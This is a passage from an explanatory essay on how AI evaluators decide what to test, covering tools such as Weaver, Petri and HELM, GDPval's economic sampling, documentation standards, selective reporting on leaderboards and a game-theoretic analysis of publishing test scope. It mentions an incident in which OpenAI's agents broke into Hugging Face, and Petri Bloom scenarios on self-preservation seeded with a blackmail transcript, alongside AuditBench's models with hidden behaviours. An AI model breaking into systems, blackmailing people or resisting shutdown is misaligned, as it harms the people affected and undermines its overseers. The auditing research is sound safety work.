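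Weaver estimates a concept's relevance from the probability that GPT-2, an early language model, assigns to a sentence saying that the concept often occurs in the context of the seed. This measures what people often mention together, so a serious danger that few people have written about would probably score low.

### What the Weaver experiments found

Yang and colleagues compared Weaver's trees with lists of concepts for four tasks. The lists for detecting hateful memes and pedestrians came from earlier research. The lists for classifying opinions on feminism and climate change combined the concepts that 20 participants had thought of without Weaver. On average, the trees contained 91% of the listed concepts, and about 81% of the links in a sample were valid.

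The results for feminism and climate change therefore show that the language model suggested most of what the participants listed. They can't show whether it also finds things that all the participants overlooked, because those weren't on the list. The trees were much longer than the lists, which averaged 144 concepts, so a tester who looks only at the first ten suggestions will miss most of the tree.

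The same 20 participants, all graduate students, tested how well ChatGPT classified sentences about feminism and about climate change. Each spent 30 minutes on each topic, using Weaver for one and a comparison tool for the other. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of topic and tool. Both tools suggested test sentences, but only Weaver suggested concepts.

Participants identified 57.6% more concepts with Weaver. Some of the increase may be because picking a suggestion is easier than thinking of a concept and typing it. But their concepts also fell into 47.7% more clusters of similar ideas, and picking several versions of the same idea wouldn't have increased the number of clusters.

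Participants found about 11 failing cases whether or not they used Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect that Weaver's users would find more in longer sessions because the others would run out of concepts, which is plausible but untested. Weaver might still be useful if the failures found with it covered a wider range of problems, and 76% of participants agreed that it helped them find more diverse bugs, but that is only their opinion. CheckList provides better evidence that a tool for choosing tests also finds more faults.

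Weaver also introduced its own bias. In the feminism task, people who used it explored violence much more often, but rarely reached STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), which others had thought of unaided. Yang and colleagues suspect that the tool's suggestions anchored its users. Something similar happened to the MBA students who saw examples, so testers have good reason to write their own list before opening the tool.

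To get useful suggestions, the tester also has to know what to ask the tool. One developer, whose software explained code to its users, first typed "reasons why people look for code summary" and got generic suggestions. Asking about the difficulties novice programmers have with code for charts produced much more useful ones. Another developer discovered that a model for turning transcripts into instructions always kept the original order of events, even when the steps needed rearranging.

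Weaver ran on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is now obsolete. When the researchers tried Llama 2, an open model, its tree for climate change contained 83% of the participants' concepts, compared with 91% for text-davinci-003. Newer models would probably make better suggestions, but people could still anchor on those suggestions.

### Models that write and run the tests

Later systems automate more of the tester's work. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method in which a "scientist" model invents tasks for a "subject" model, which can be a copy of itself. The researchers supply the two models and a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting.

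In each round, the scientist receives a random sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new kind, with instructions and a scoring method. It adjusts the difficulty to the subject and discards the proposal if it isn't "interestingly new" compared with the most similar earlier tasks. The subject then attempts the task several times. The system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness, and eventually writes a report on both.

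With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

The researchers recruited people online to check tasks and answers. These reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their marks agreed fairly well with the automatic ones (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), though agreement was lower on very difficult tasks and the automatic marking was slightly lenient. These checks support the quality of the individual tasks but don't show whether the collection includes what users or regulators need to know.

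With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, the model that proposes tasks, and GPT-4o still as the subject, the system produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Many were more unusual, such as designing a language for an underwater species that navigates by echoes. Novelty is a poor guide to importance, though, since few people need such a language. The choice of scientist influences the scope of the tests, much as the choice of human tester does. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists and running their system alongside existing tests.

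Other systems look for harmful behaviour in longer conversations. Anthropic released one of them, Petri, in 2025. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) explains that Petri uses three models: an auditor invents a scenario and plays the user and any software tools, a target responds, and a judge scores the transcript. Each audit starts from a seed instruction that describes what to look for.

The seeds largely determine what Petri tests. The auditor can improvise the details of a scenario, but it is unlikely to explore a subject that no seed mentions. Petri's second version came with 181 seeds, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). A team that runs only these is relying on Petri's developers to have thought of everything relevant.

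*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours that the researchers already know about. For one method, the researchers ran 106 Petri seeds three times on each model, which produced about 318 transcripts. Another AI agent then received the 50 transcripts that the judge had scored as most bizarre or concerning, and investigated the model. Selecting transcripts this way saves time but favours dramatic behaviour. Transcripts of a chatbot slightly favouring one brand of painkiller might never reach the top 50. Somebody also had to think of the hidden behaviours, so finding them all wouldn't prove that a method can find unexpected ones.

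Petri Bloom, a related tool, also writes the scenarios. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used it to generate scenarios from a definition of self-preservation and one example, a transcript involving blackmail. A small model, GPT-5.4-mini, produced 36 valid scenarios out of the 40 requested. The paper tested every model on the same 36, with a judge that also scored how realistic each scenario was and whether the model seemed to recognise a test.

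Reusing the scenarios makes the models easier to compare, but every model then gets a test with the same gaps. The blackmail example may have steered the scenarios towards blackmail, as examples steered the MBA students. Generating a second set of scenarios from a different example would show how much the example affected them. *Audit tools of the trade* reports a related problem: the behaviour an auditor brings out can depend on the context researchers give the auditor.

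### Criteria that change during grading

People think of some criteria only when they see what a model does. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this "criteria drift". They observed it while testing a tool called EvalGen. In EvalGen, a language model suggests criteria, and a person edits them and grades some outputs. The software looks for automatic checks that match the person's grades.

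Nine practitioners used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Most worked on a model that picked out the names of up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the criteria EvalGen suggested matched what they wanted. But five changed their criteria as they graded.

Participants using EvalGen changed their criteria in two ways. Sometimes they wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and sometimes they reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another realised only while grading that the instructions didn't settle whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike". One participant thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples before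 choosing criteria.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would have helped, because new outputs would keep raising new questions, as new cases do in court. The study had only nine participants, who worked briefly on a small task, so it can't establish that criteria never settle. But it does show that experienced developers can miss criteria even when a model suggests some, so a list fixed in advance will probably be incomplete.

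Adding a criterion is usually an improvement, but relaxing one because the model keeps failing it is more worrying, since the standard then depends on the model being tested. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people added and refined criteria after seeing outputs, and that language models did too. The paper raises the question of how much of this is a real change of mind and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs.

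An evaluator can reduce the problem by developing the criteria on trial outputs from several models, then finalizing the criteria before grading new outputs from every model. If a new kind of failure appears later, the evaluator can add a criterion and regrade all the models. If a model fails a criterion, the evaluator should relax it only for a reason that would still apply if the model had passed.

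Human judgement also helps remove suggestions. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic system, on descriptions of Amazon products. EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions and SPADE's nine caught 49%, with the same rate of false alarms. On summaries of medical calls, the two systems did equally well, though SPADE used five checks and EvalGen three. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and decided which outputs were bad, which gave EvalGen an advantage. Still, the comparison shows that more checks don't necessarily catch more faults.

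### Do models share their makers' blind spots?

A language model learns from text that people wrote, and its developer then trains it to respond in ways the developer likes. When the model suggests what to test, it might therefore overlook the same things as its developer. Most of the evidence concerns the narrower question of whether models make the same mistakes as each other.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or share a developer or underlying design. So using an auditor and a judge from the target's own developer is risky, and replacing them with other leading models may help less than expected.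 But the study measured only shared wrong answers, not whether models leave the same topics off a list.

Models used as judges also have consistent blind spots. In *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025), researchers had a model write 100 deliberately flawed programs in COBOL, an old business programming language, and gave them to model judges. Human experts found several kinds of error that the judges repeatedly missed, and wrote hints to point the judges to them. This suggests that people's and models' blind spots at least partly differ. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that evaluations may lose this variety of opinion when models replace human judges.

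Studies of tools for choosing tests suggest that people and AI models do not all overlook the same things. People using Weaver and people working without it each explored topics that the other group rarely reached. Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed tasks that GPT-4o did not. However, GPT-4 showed signs of the same confirmation bias as human software testers when it designed tests.

None of these studies compared a model's suggestions with those of its developers. Researchers could do so using incidents that surprised a developer, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They would ask a model trained before the incident to list the 20 most important things to test in such a system, then compare its list with the tests the developer had planned. The limit of 20 matters because a long enough list would include almost anything. If models missed most of the problems that had surprised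 their own developers, but did list problems that had surprised other companies, that would be good evidence that models share their developers' blind spots.

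## Deriving the scope from a stated purpose

Prompts and software can lengthen a list of possible tests, but an evaluator still has to decide which ones to keep. Several methods replace part of that decision with a rule. The evaluator can derive tests from the intended use, count experts' votes, fill in a grid, sample from a defined population of tasks, or rate every task on common scales. Rules make the choice easier to check, but someone has to decide what goes into them.

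Suppose a city council plans an AI assistant that tells people which benefits they can claim and helps them apply. The council has no agreed list of tests for the assistant, and the people who will depend on it won't be choosing the tests.

### Working down from the intended use

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), short for evidence-centred benchmark design, adapts evidence-centred design from educational testing to AI benchmarks. Designers first state which systems the benchmark is for, who will use the results and for what purpose. They then work through five modules. In this framework, "capability" also includes tendencies such as stereotyping.

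| Module | What the designers decide | The council's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What to measure, and how to define it | Correct advice about entitlement |
| Content | Which test items could provide evidence of it | 2,000 questions based on past claims |
| Adaptation | How to instruct or prepare each model | The same instructions and benefit rules for every model |
| Assembly | Which items to use, and how many | 300 questions, with at least 20 on each benefit |
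| Evidence | How to score each answer and combine the scores | Benefits officers mark the answers, and the council averages the marks for each benefit |

In every module, designers describe their choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence. The council might justify using past claims by arguing that they resemble the questions people will ask, and support this by having advice workers compare the test questions with a month of real enquiries. A worksheet turns the procedure into 20 questions. Two are about the intended use. Each module has three, except the evidence module, which has six because it treats scoring and combining separately.

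Liu and colleagues tried the worksheet on three existing benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions that real people had asked, and the other two both reuse it alongside other datasets. One researcher filled in each worksheet using the paper that introduced the benchmark, and at least two others checked it. They found little in any of the papers about who should use the results or how. HELM's developers explicitly left users to work out which results mattered to them.

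SuperGLUE includes a test of causal reasoning without defining causal reasoning or explaining how it contributes to general language understanding. HELM uses BoolQ to measure social bias, although BoolQ wasn't designed for that, and gives no reason to think it would work. Its bias measure counts words associated with different groups, such as common surnames, and compares the counts with an equal distribution. HELM doesn't explain why the counts should be equal, and they probably shouldn't be for a set of questions about Mexican history.

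Other gaps concerned how people run the tests. HELM uses up to 1,000 items from each dataset, but Liu and colleagues found no description of how its developers chose those items. The BoolQ and SuperGLUE papers let users decide how to prompt or train a model, so published scores may not be comparable. When developers justified a scoring method at all, they often only called it standard or cited earlier work. They rarely gathered evidence that their choices produced valid measurements.

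These findings show that the benchmarks are poorly documented, but they don't prove that the benchmarks measure the wrong things. The researchers read only the papers, so they could have missed explanations on a website or in the code. They also haven't tested whether people who use the worksheet build better benchmarks, and they warn that some users will treat it as a checklist.

The most important judgement is how to state the purpose, which comes before the modules. If the council states its purpose as "reduce calls to the benefits office", it could build a well-documented test that an assistant passes by discouraging people from claiming benefits.

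### Asking a panel what is essential

Even with a good purpose, the council needs to know whether its test items match that purpose. Psychologists call this match content validity, and the worksheet suggests asking outside experts or users to judge it. Such reviews can find serious faults. In one benchmark for stereotyping, researchers found an item that said Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim. Both statements are true, so preferring them doesn't show that a model stereotypes anyone.

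The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to count experts' opinions in 1975. Each member of a panel says whether an item is essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If *n* of the *N* members call it essential, its content validity ratio is

$$\mathrm{CVR}=\frac{n-N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio runs from −1, when nobody calls the item essential, to 1, when everybody does. It is 0 when half do. If eight out of ten do, it is (8 − 5)/5, or 0.6. The evaluator sets a minimum and drops the items below it.

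That minimum should depend on the size of the panel, because some agreement happens by chance. If ten people voted by tossing coins, each item would have a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more votes, so about two items out of 40 would reach a ratio of 0.6 regardless of merit. Requiring nine votes, a ratio of 0.8, would cut that chance to 1.1%.

A high ratio shows that the panel agrees about an item on the list. Ten engineers who built the assistant might all call "calculates the weekly payment correctly" essential, giving it a ratio of 1. But they can't vote for "explains how to appeal against a refusal" if nobody has put it on the list.

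Adding panellists helps only if they notice different things. Suppose each has a 30% chance of noticing that appeals are missing. If ten panellists think independently, the chance that they all miss this is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If they all think alike, it is still 70%. Most real panels will fall in between.

A mixed panel can notice more, but what it finds may be lost when all its votes are combined into one ratio. Suppose five officers and five claimants vote on the appeals item, and all the claimants but only one officer call it essential. Six votes out of ten give a ratio of 0.2, so the item would fail a minimum of 0.6. Calculated separately, the ratio is 1 for claimants and −0.6 for officers. The council should report both figures and discuss the item. It should also ask the panellists for missing items before showing them the list, because Bond and colleagues found in experiments that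 seeing examples makes people miss more.

### A grid with visible gaps

The developers of HELM tried to make omissions visible by listing what they might test before choosing any datasets. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, defined a "scenario" as a task in a particular domain and language, such as answering questions about doctors' notes in English. They built the grid in three steps:

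1. They listed tasks from the research topics at a major conference on language processing. They removed those that didn't suit an English text model and kept the ones they judged to be "user-facing", such as answering questions and summarising. This led to 16 core scenarios.
2. They listed desirable qualities from the topics of AI conferences. They mostly kept those they could measure without knowing how the model was built or where people would use it. This left accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.
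3. They crossed the 16 scenarios with the seven qualities, which gave 112 cells, and measured 98 of them, or 87.5%.

Of the 14 empty cells, eight are for bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice tests, in which the model writes no text to examine. The other six are for calibration, robustness and fairness on two sets of articles to summarise. Liang and colleagues doubted, for example, that altering the input text, their usual test of robustness, would be valid for long summaries.

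Before HELM, the 30 models in the study had results on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios. HELM raised this to 96.0%, and technical problems prevented the rest. The original papers for two well-known models had no datasets in common, so testing them under the same conditions was an improvement. But both percentages measure coverage of only the 16 scenarios that HELM chose. Earlier work had used 405 datasets, and a model tested on dozens of those outside the 16 scenarios could still have had 0% coverage.

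A filled cell can also cover very little. HELM's only test for sentiment analysis uses English film reviews. Liang and colleagues lacked the engineering time to add more datasets, and this one came with the altered reviews they needed to test robustness. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) praises HELM overall but describes this part as "narrow but very dense". A council that wanted to detect distress in claimants' letters would learn little from a test on film reviews.

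The developers published a long list of what was missing, including customer service, medical and financial text, and differences in performance by users' age or socioeconomic status. They also admitted that they had overlooked a user-facing task, turning data into text. A tool such as Weaver might suggest more rows, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every task in advance, because new technology leads people to think of new uses.

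Their rule for choosing qualities also excluded accessibility, legality and human oversight, because assessing these requires knowledge of the social setting. This makes sense for a general benchmark, because its developers can't know where every model will be used. The council knows where its model will be used, so it has no reason to copy the exclusion.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs HELM, later released smaller sets of tests. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) concentrated on general capabilities. *HELM Capabilities* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) uses five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro for knowledge and Omni-MATH for mathematics. The original grid covered only English. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) added a separate leaderboard with seven Arabic benchmarks.

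HELM entered maintenance mode in June 2026, according to the project documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. People can still use the software, but CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* sets no fixed schedule for new versions and says the maintainers can no longer actively support research collaborations. HELM's developers intended it to be a "living benchmark", which requires people with the time to keep adding to it.

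### Sampling work by its economic value

OpenAI used economic statistics to decide which kinds of work to test. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, followed this procedure:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product.
2. In each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting them by relevance, importance and frequency. The tasks came from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and GPT-4o classified them.
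3. Professionals from the resulting 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. They had 14 years' experience on average, and they matched their tasks to O\*NET's descriptions to cover each job broadly.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation. A developer that follows a rule like this can't just pick the jobs its models do best. But OpenAI chose the thresholds, and an occupation whose tasks are 59% digital gets no tests.

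Using total wages is also a value judgement. An occupation with a million workers earning $35,000 each ($35 billion in total) ranks below one with 300,000 workers earning $150,000 each ($45 billion). Unpaid carers add nothing to the total. Each occupation that qualifies contributes the same number of tasks to the published set, whatever its total wages.

Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical work from GDPval, along with tasks that need personal data, proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication between people. They also gave models the full context for each task, although people at work often have to find out what a client wants. Models did worse when the researchers supplied less context. GDPval can therefore include an occupation but omit much of its daily work, and the researchers call it a limited first version.

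Economic data can also reveal gaps in benchmarks that developers chose in other ways. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 AI agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the US labour market. GPT-5 matched a sample of the tasks to O\*NET's occupations and skills. On 90 examples, it agreed with two human annotators about 90% of the time.

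The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital but made up 1.4% of the examples, and legal work is 70% digital but made up 0.3%. Two skills, getting information and working with computers, received far more attention than their share of employment would suggest, while dealing with other people received very little.

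Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, because developers favour tasks that are easy to specify and check. This explanation fits the evidence on other benchmarks, though they inferred it from the tasks rather than asking developers. They also accept that coding deserves some extra weight, since software can help with many other kinds of work. Employment is the wrong standard for some purposes. For example, developers need to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, even though few people do that as a job.

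GDPval had the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks, at 47.8% of work domains and 58.5% of skills. These figures match 11 of O\*NET's 23 job families and 24 of its 41 skills. The families include manual trades, so a computer-based benchmark couldn't be expected to reach 100%. But a family counts as covered if just one task matches it.

Later benchmarks extend the list of occupations. *JobBench* (2026) has 130 tasks across 35 occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, whose 83 tasks add 36 occupations to GDPval's 44. The new tasks take experts a median of 4 hours, compared with 2.3 for GDPval's, and usually come with more documents. GDPWorks is not weighted by GDP, so the combined set covers more jobs but doesn't follow GDPval's economic rule.

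Counting occupations can overstate coverage. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports how many of each occupation's relevant activities its questions cover. AI models scored 0.88 on the questions for economists, but those questions covered only 2 of the 10 relevant activities. O\*NET may also be out of date. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) warns of this for the 2024 release.

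### Rating tasks on common scales

Two tests on the same subject can differ greatly in what they demand. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is a collection of questions from public benchmarks, each rated for the abilities and knowledge it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents the method, in which language models rate the questions using a written rubric for each scale. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe the resulting "demand profile" as what a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly.

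Evaluators can use these profiles to check whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Suppose the council finds a test called "reasoning about benefits" and rates the knowledge and reasoning each question needs from 0 to 5. Most questions need level 4 knowledge of benefit law but only level 1 reasoning. A model that fails may simply not know the law, and might do well if it could look up the rules. A high score wouldn't show that the model can handle difficult reasoning either, because almost none of the questions require it.

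The ratings can also help evaluators predict whether a model will succeed on a particular question. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions that need level 2 legal knowledge and 30% of those that need level 4. It would score 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. If 80% of the council's enquiries are at level 2 and the rest at level 4, the model should be expected to answer 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, of them correctly. This assumes that benchmark questions and enquiries at the same level are otherwise equally hard for the model, which the council should check on a sample of real enquiries.

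Someone still has to decide which demands should have a scale. The profiles describe what a solver needs to answer correctly, so they leave out whether the model is patient with a confused claimant. Rating the questions also can't add subjects missing from the existing benchmarks they come from.

### Five lists for one benefits assistant

Each method would give the council a different list of tests. The table shows these lists, assuming the council follows each method fairly literally and applies GDPval's economic rule to last year's benefit payments.

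| Method | Starting point | Likely tests | Likely omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working down from the use (ECBD) | The purpose "people receive what they are entitled to" | Correct advice, and asking for missing facts | Anything outside that purpose, such as what to do when a claimant mentions suicide |
| Expert panel | Votes by officers and claimants | Deadlines, appeals and plain language | Items that nobody proposed or only a minority wanted |
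| Grid (HELM) | Question answering crossed with seven qualities | Spelling mistakes, dialects, overconfidence and offensive replies | Accessibility, legality and handing a case to a human |
| Economic sampling (GDPval) | The benefits with the highest total payments | Written tasks about housing and disability benefits | Small emergency grants, conversations and personal data |
| Common scales (ADeLe) | The difficulty of existing questions | Questions that combine several complicated rules | Patience, respect and local rules that no public benchmark covers |

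The economic rule fits this case especially badly, because a £50 emergency grant adds almost nothing to total payments, but a family may need it to eat that week. The council could instead sample last year's enquiries, so that common questions appear often whatever sum is involved. But a random sample may include few or no rare cases. If 1% of enquiries come from people facing eviction, a random sample of 200 will include two of them on average and has a 13% chance of including none.

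The council can solve this by deliberately including 50 eviction enquiries and deciding separately how much weight to give them. If it wants to estimate how often the assistant is right overall, these enquiries should count for 1% of the score. If it wants to prevent the worst harm, it should report their results separately and set a minimum standard for them.

Combining several methods would be safer than relying on one and need not take long. The council could state its purpose, draw a sample of enquiries, then ask claimants and officers what is missing. It could arrange the results in a grid and check that each row includes some difficult questions. Differences between the lists are worth investigating. If the claimants all want tests about appeals but the log contains no such enquiries, people who were refused may have been going to an advice charity instead of the council.

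## Publishing, hiding and sharing the choice of tests

Other people can challenge an evaluator's choice of tests only if they can see it. But once the choice is published, developers may train their models for the subjects it includes and neglect the rest. Evaluators have to decide how much to publish, and when. They can also let outsiders help choose the tests.

### What documentation standards ask for

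*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) set out 46 criteria for a good benchmark and scored 24 benchmarks against them. Sixteen were for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and eight were for other kinds of AI. A benchmark got 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for acknowledging the issue without dealing with it, and 0 otherwise. At least two researchers reviewed each benchmark and agreed on the scores.

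Several criteria concern scope. Developers should define the ability they are testing, explain how the tasks relate to it, describe who will use the benchmark and for what, and state how people should and shouldn't interpret the score. They should also document why they chose the tasks, their assumptions about values, and the benchmark's limitations. The criterion on limitations comes closest to requiring developers to say what a benchmark leaves out.

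The benchmarks averaged 10.7 points for design, which includes most of the questions about purpose, and Reuel and colleagues treat 10 as reasonably good. The average for implementation was lower, at 6.1. For example, 14 of the 24 benchmarks had no measure of uncertainty for their results, and 17 had no easy script for reproducing them. MMLU scored lowest overall with 5.5, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. The developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

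Version 0.5 of MLCommons' safety benchmark, the predecessor of AILuminate, got the highest design score. Its documentation specified an adult in Western Europe or North America chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. It described three kinds of user: a typical adult, an adult with malicious intentions and an adult at risk of harm, the last two without technical sophistication. A school reading this can see that the benchmark doesn't cover its pupils. Good documentation can therefore stop people from misusing a narrow benchmark, but it doesn't make the benchmark broader.

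BetterBench gives equal weight to every criterion within a stage, so leaving out code comments lowers a benchmark's score as much as failing to report its limitations. Reuel and colleagues accept that developers could raise their scores by meeting only the easy criteria, but argue that this would still be an improvement. They also say the scores can't establish whether a benchmark is valid or suits a particular use.

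Other guidance covers scope more directly. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state which ability each test measures and which threat it relates to. This helps readers judge the reported tests more than it helps them notice missing ones. The International Network's 2026 guidance asks evaluators to acknowledge what they excluded, but acknowledging an omission is easier than justifying it. A statement such as "We did not test financial advice" gives readers little to dispute unless the evaluator adds a reason they can check, such as "because the chatbot refuses all questions about money".

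There is little evidence on whether such standards change what evaluators do. Reuel and colleagues scored benchmarks whose developers had never agreed to follow their criteria, and the same is true of the three that Liu and colleagues examined, so both studies describe the problem before any standard took effect. Testing whether a standard helps would require comparing benchmarks from before and after their developers adopted it.

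### Choosing which results to show

Even if every benchmark were well documented, developers could still choose which results to publish. Reuel and colleagues point out that developers report whichever benchmarks they see fit and don't have to explain why. Developers have an interest in the choice because good scores attract customers and investors.

Suppose two models are equally good, and chance decides which of them does better on each of 20 tests. Each model has an 87% chance of winning at least eight. Its developer could then publish a table of eight tests in which it beats its rival every time. Every number in the table would be true, but a reader would need to know about the other 12 tests to see that the models are equal.

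A developer can also choose among versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, then Arena), a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that a handful of developers could privately test several variants of a model, publish the best score and retract the others. In the most extreme case, one developer tested 27 private variants before a public release.

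Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If each variant's score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer that tests only one variant doesn't get this advantage.

According to The Decoder, the researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had been deactivated without explanation, while the site had officially marked only 47 as deprecated. Some models must be in both groups, since the counts add up to more than 243. Removing models can distort the rankings if other models' positions depended on comparisons with them.

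Singh and colleagues had a stake in the findings because they had submitted their own open-weight model, Aya Expanse. In a passage that Willison quotes, they say the study began when the model seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than proprietary models did. They asked the organisers about this in November 2024 and learned that some developers were privately testing several variants. Their stake is a reason to check the findings, but it doesn't make the counts wrong.

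LMArena rejected the study's conclusions. It argued that its rankings reflect millions of real preferences, and that testing before release is good if it helps developers give people what they prefer. That is a fair defence of choosing the best variant to release, as long as the variants really differ and the developer releases the one that people voted for, but a weaker defence of comparing that variant's score with that of a rival that had only one attempt.

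LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also argued that the selection bias disappears quickly as people cast new votes. How quickly depends on the number of votes. LMArena used to announce a model's score once it had 2,000 votes, including those from before release. If those votes made the score 20 points too high, another 2,000 unbiased votes would reduce the error to about 10 points, and 18,000 would reduce it to about 2. The bias is therefore largest when the developer announces the model and newspapers report its rank.

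LMArena promised to state that every developer may test several variants, to mark retired models clearly, and to change how it handles pre-release scores. According to its *Leaderboard Policy*, it has also logged every change to its methods since September 2025. Even when every developer may test several variants, large companies have more opportunity to do so because they can afford to make more variants than universities can.

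### Why publishing the scope has a cost

Publishing everything would make selective reporting easier to detect, but it would also show developers what they can safely neglect. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, analyses this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer.

The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society, each weighted by its relevance. (This is the same quantity as the true value *U* in the scope-error formula.) But the evaluator knows of only some of these tasks. The developer also knows of only some, possibly including tasks that the evaluator has never thought of, and doesn't know exactly which tasks the evaluator knows. The game has three steps:

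1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer builds a model to get the highest score it can.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks, tests the model and publishes the score.

Suppose the developer can choose between two training plans. As in the first section's example, coding and translation each have a relevance of 0.3, and safe advice has 0.4.

| Plan | Coding | Translation | Safe advice | Score on coding and translation | True value |
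|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Broad | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the evaluator announces that it will test only coding and translation, the developer chooses the narrow plan, and society gets a model worth 0.14 less than it could have had. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't help, because the developer would still know which subjects they cover.

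Suppose a fixed public set leaves something out. Truong and colleagues prove that, whatever scoring rule the evaluator uses, some combination of omitted tasks and relevances will make the developer's best choice fall short of the best for society. Their proof uses a case in which one omitted task matters more than all the published ones combined, so it doesn't show that every public benchmark causes harm. If training for the published tasks also improved a model's advice enough, the developer's best choice could still be the best for society.

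### One task at random

Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list of tasks secret and scores the model on one drawn at random. In the example, the narrow plan's expected score is 0.9 − 0.6*q*, where *q* is the probability the developer gives to a test of safe advice. The broad plan scores 0.8 whichever task is drawn, so the developer should choose it if *q* is above one sixth.

This works even if the evaluator has no test of safe advice, as long as the developer believes it might have one. An evaluator that knows less than the developer can therefore get a better model by revealing less, which Truong and colleagues recognise is counterintuitive.

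They also prove a limit on how far the developer's choice can fall short. It uses two quantities. *B* is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to performance on any one task. In the example it is 0.5, because the two plans score 0.3 and 0.8 on safe advice. The second quantity is the distance between each task's true relevance *r* and the probability *p* that the developer gives it:

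$$D=\frac12\sum_t |r_t-p_t|$$

*D* is 0 when the developer's expectations match the true relevances exactly, and 1 when the developer expects only irrelevant tasks. The theorem states that

$$\text{shortfall}\le 4BD$$

If the developer expects coding, translation and advice with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, *D* is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2 and the limit is 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The developer chooses the broad plan because 0.2 is more than one sixth, so the actual shortfall is zero.

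With probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the developer chooses the narrow plan and the shortfall is 0.14. *D* is now 0.3, so the limit is 0.6. This limit is useless because no shortfall can be larger than *B*, which is 0.5. The same is true whenever *D* is 0.25 or more.

A shorter proof gives a better limit. Let *d* be how much better the ideal model does on a task than the developer's model. The developer chose the model with the highest expected score, so the sum of *p* times *d* over all tasks can't be positive. Subtracting this sum from the shortfall therefore can't make the result smaller than the shortfall:

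$$\sum_t r_t d_t\;\le\;\sum_t (r_t-p_t)\,d_t\;\le\;B\sum_t|r_t-p_t|\;=\;2BD$$

This halves the limit, so it is informative until *D* reaches one half. But evaluators can't easily use it to decide how much to hide, because they don't know the true relevances or what the developer expects.

### Noisy scores and leaked information

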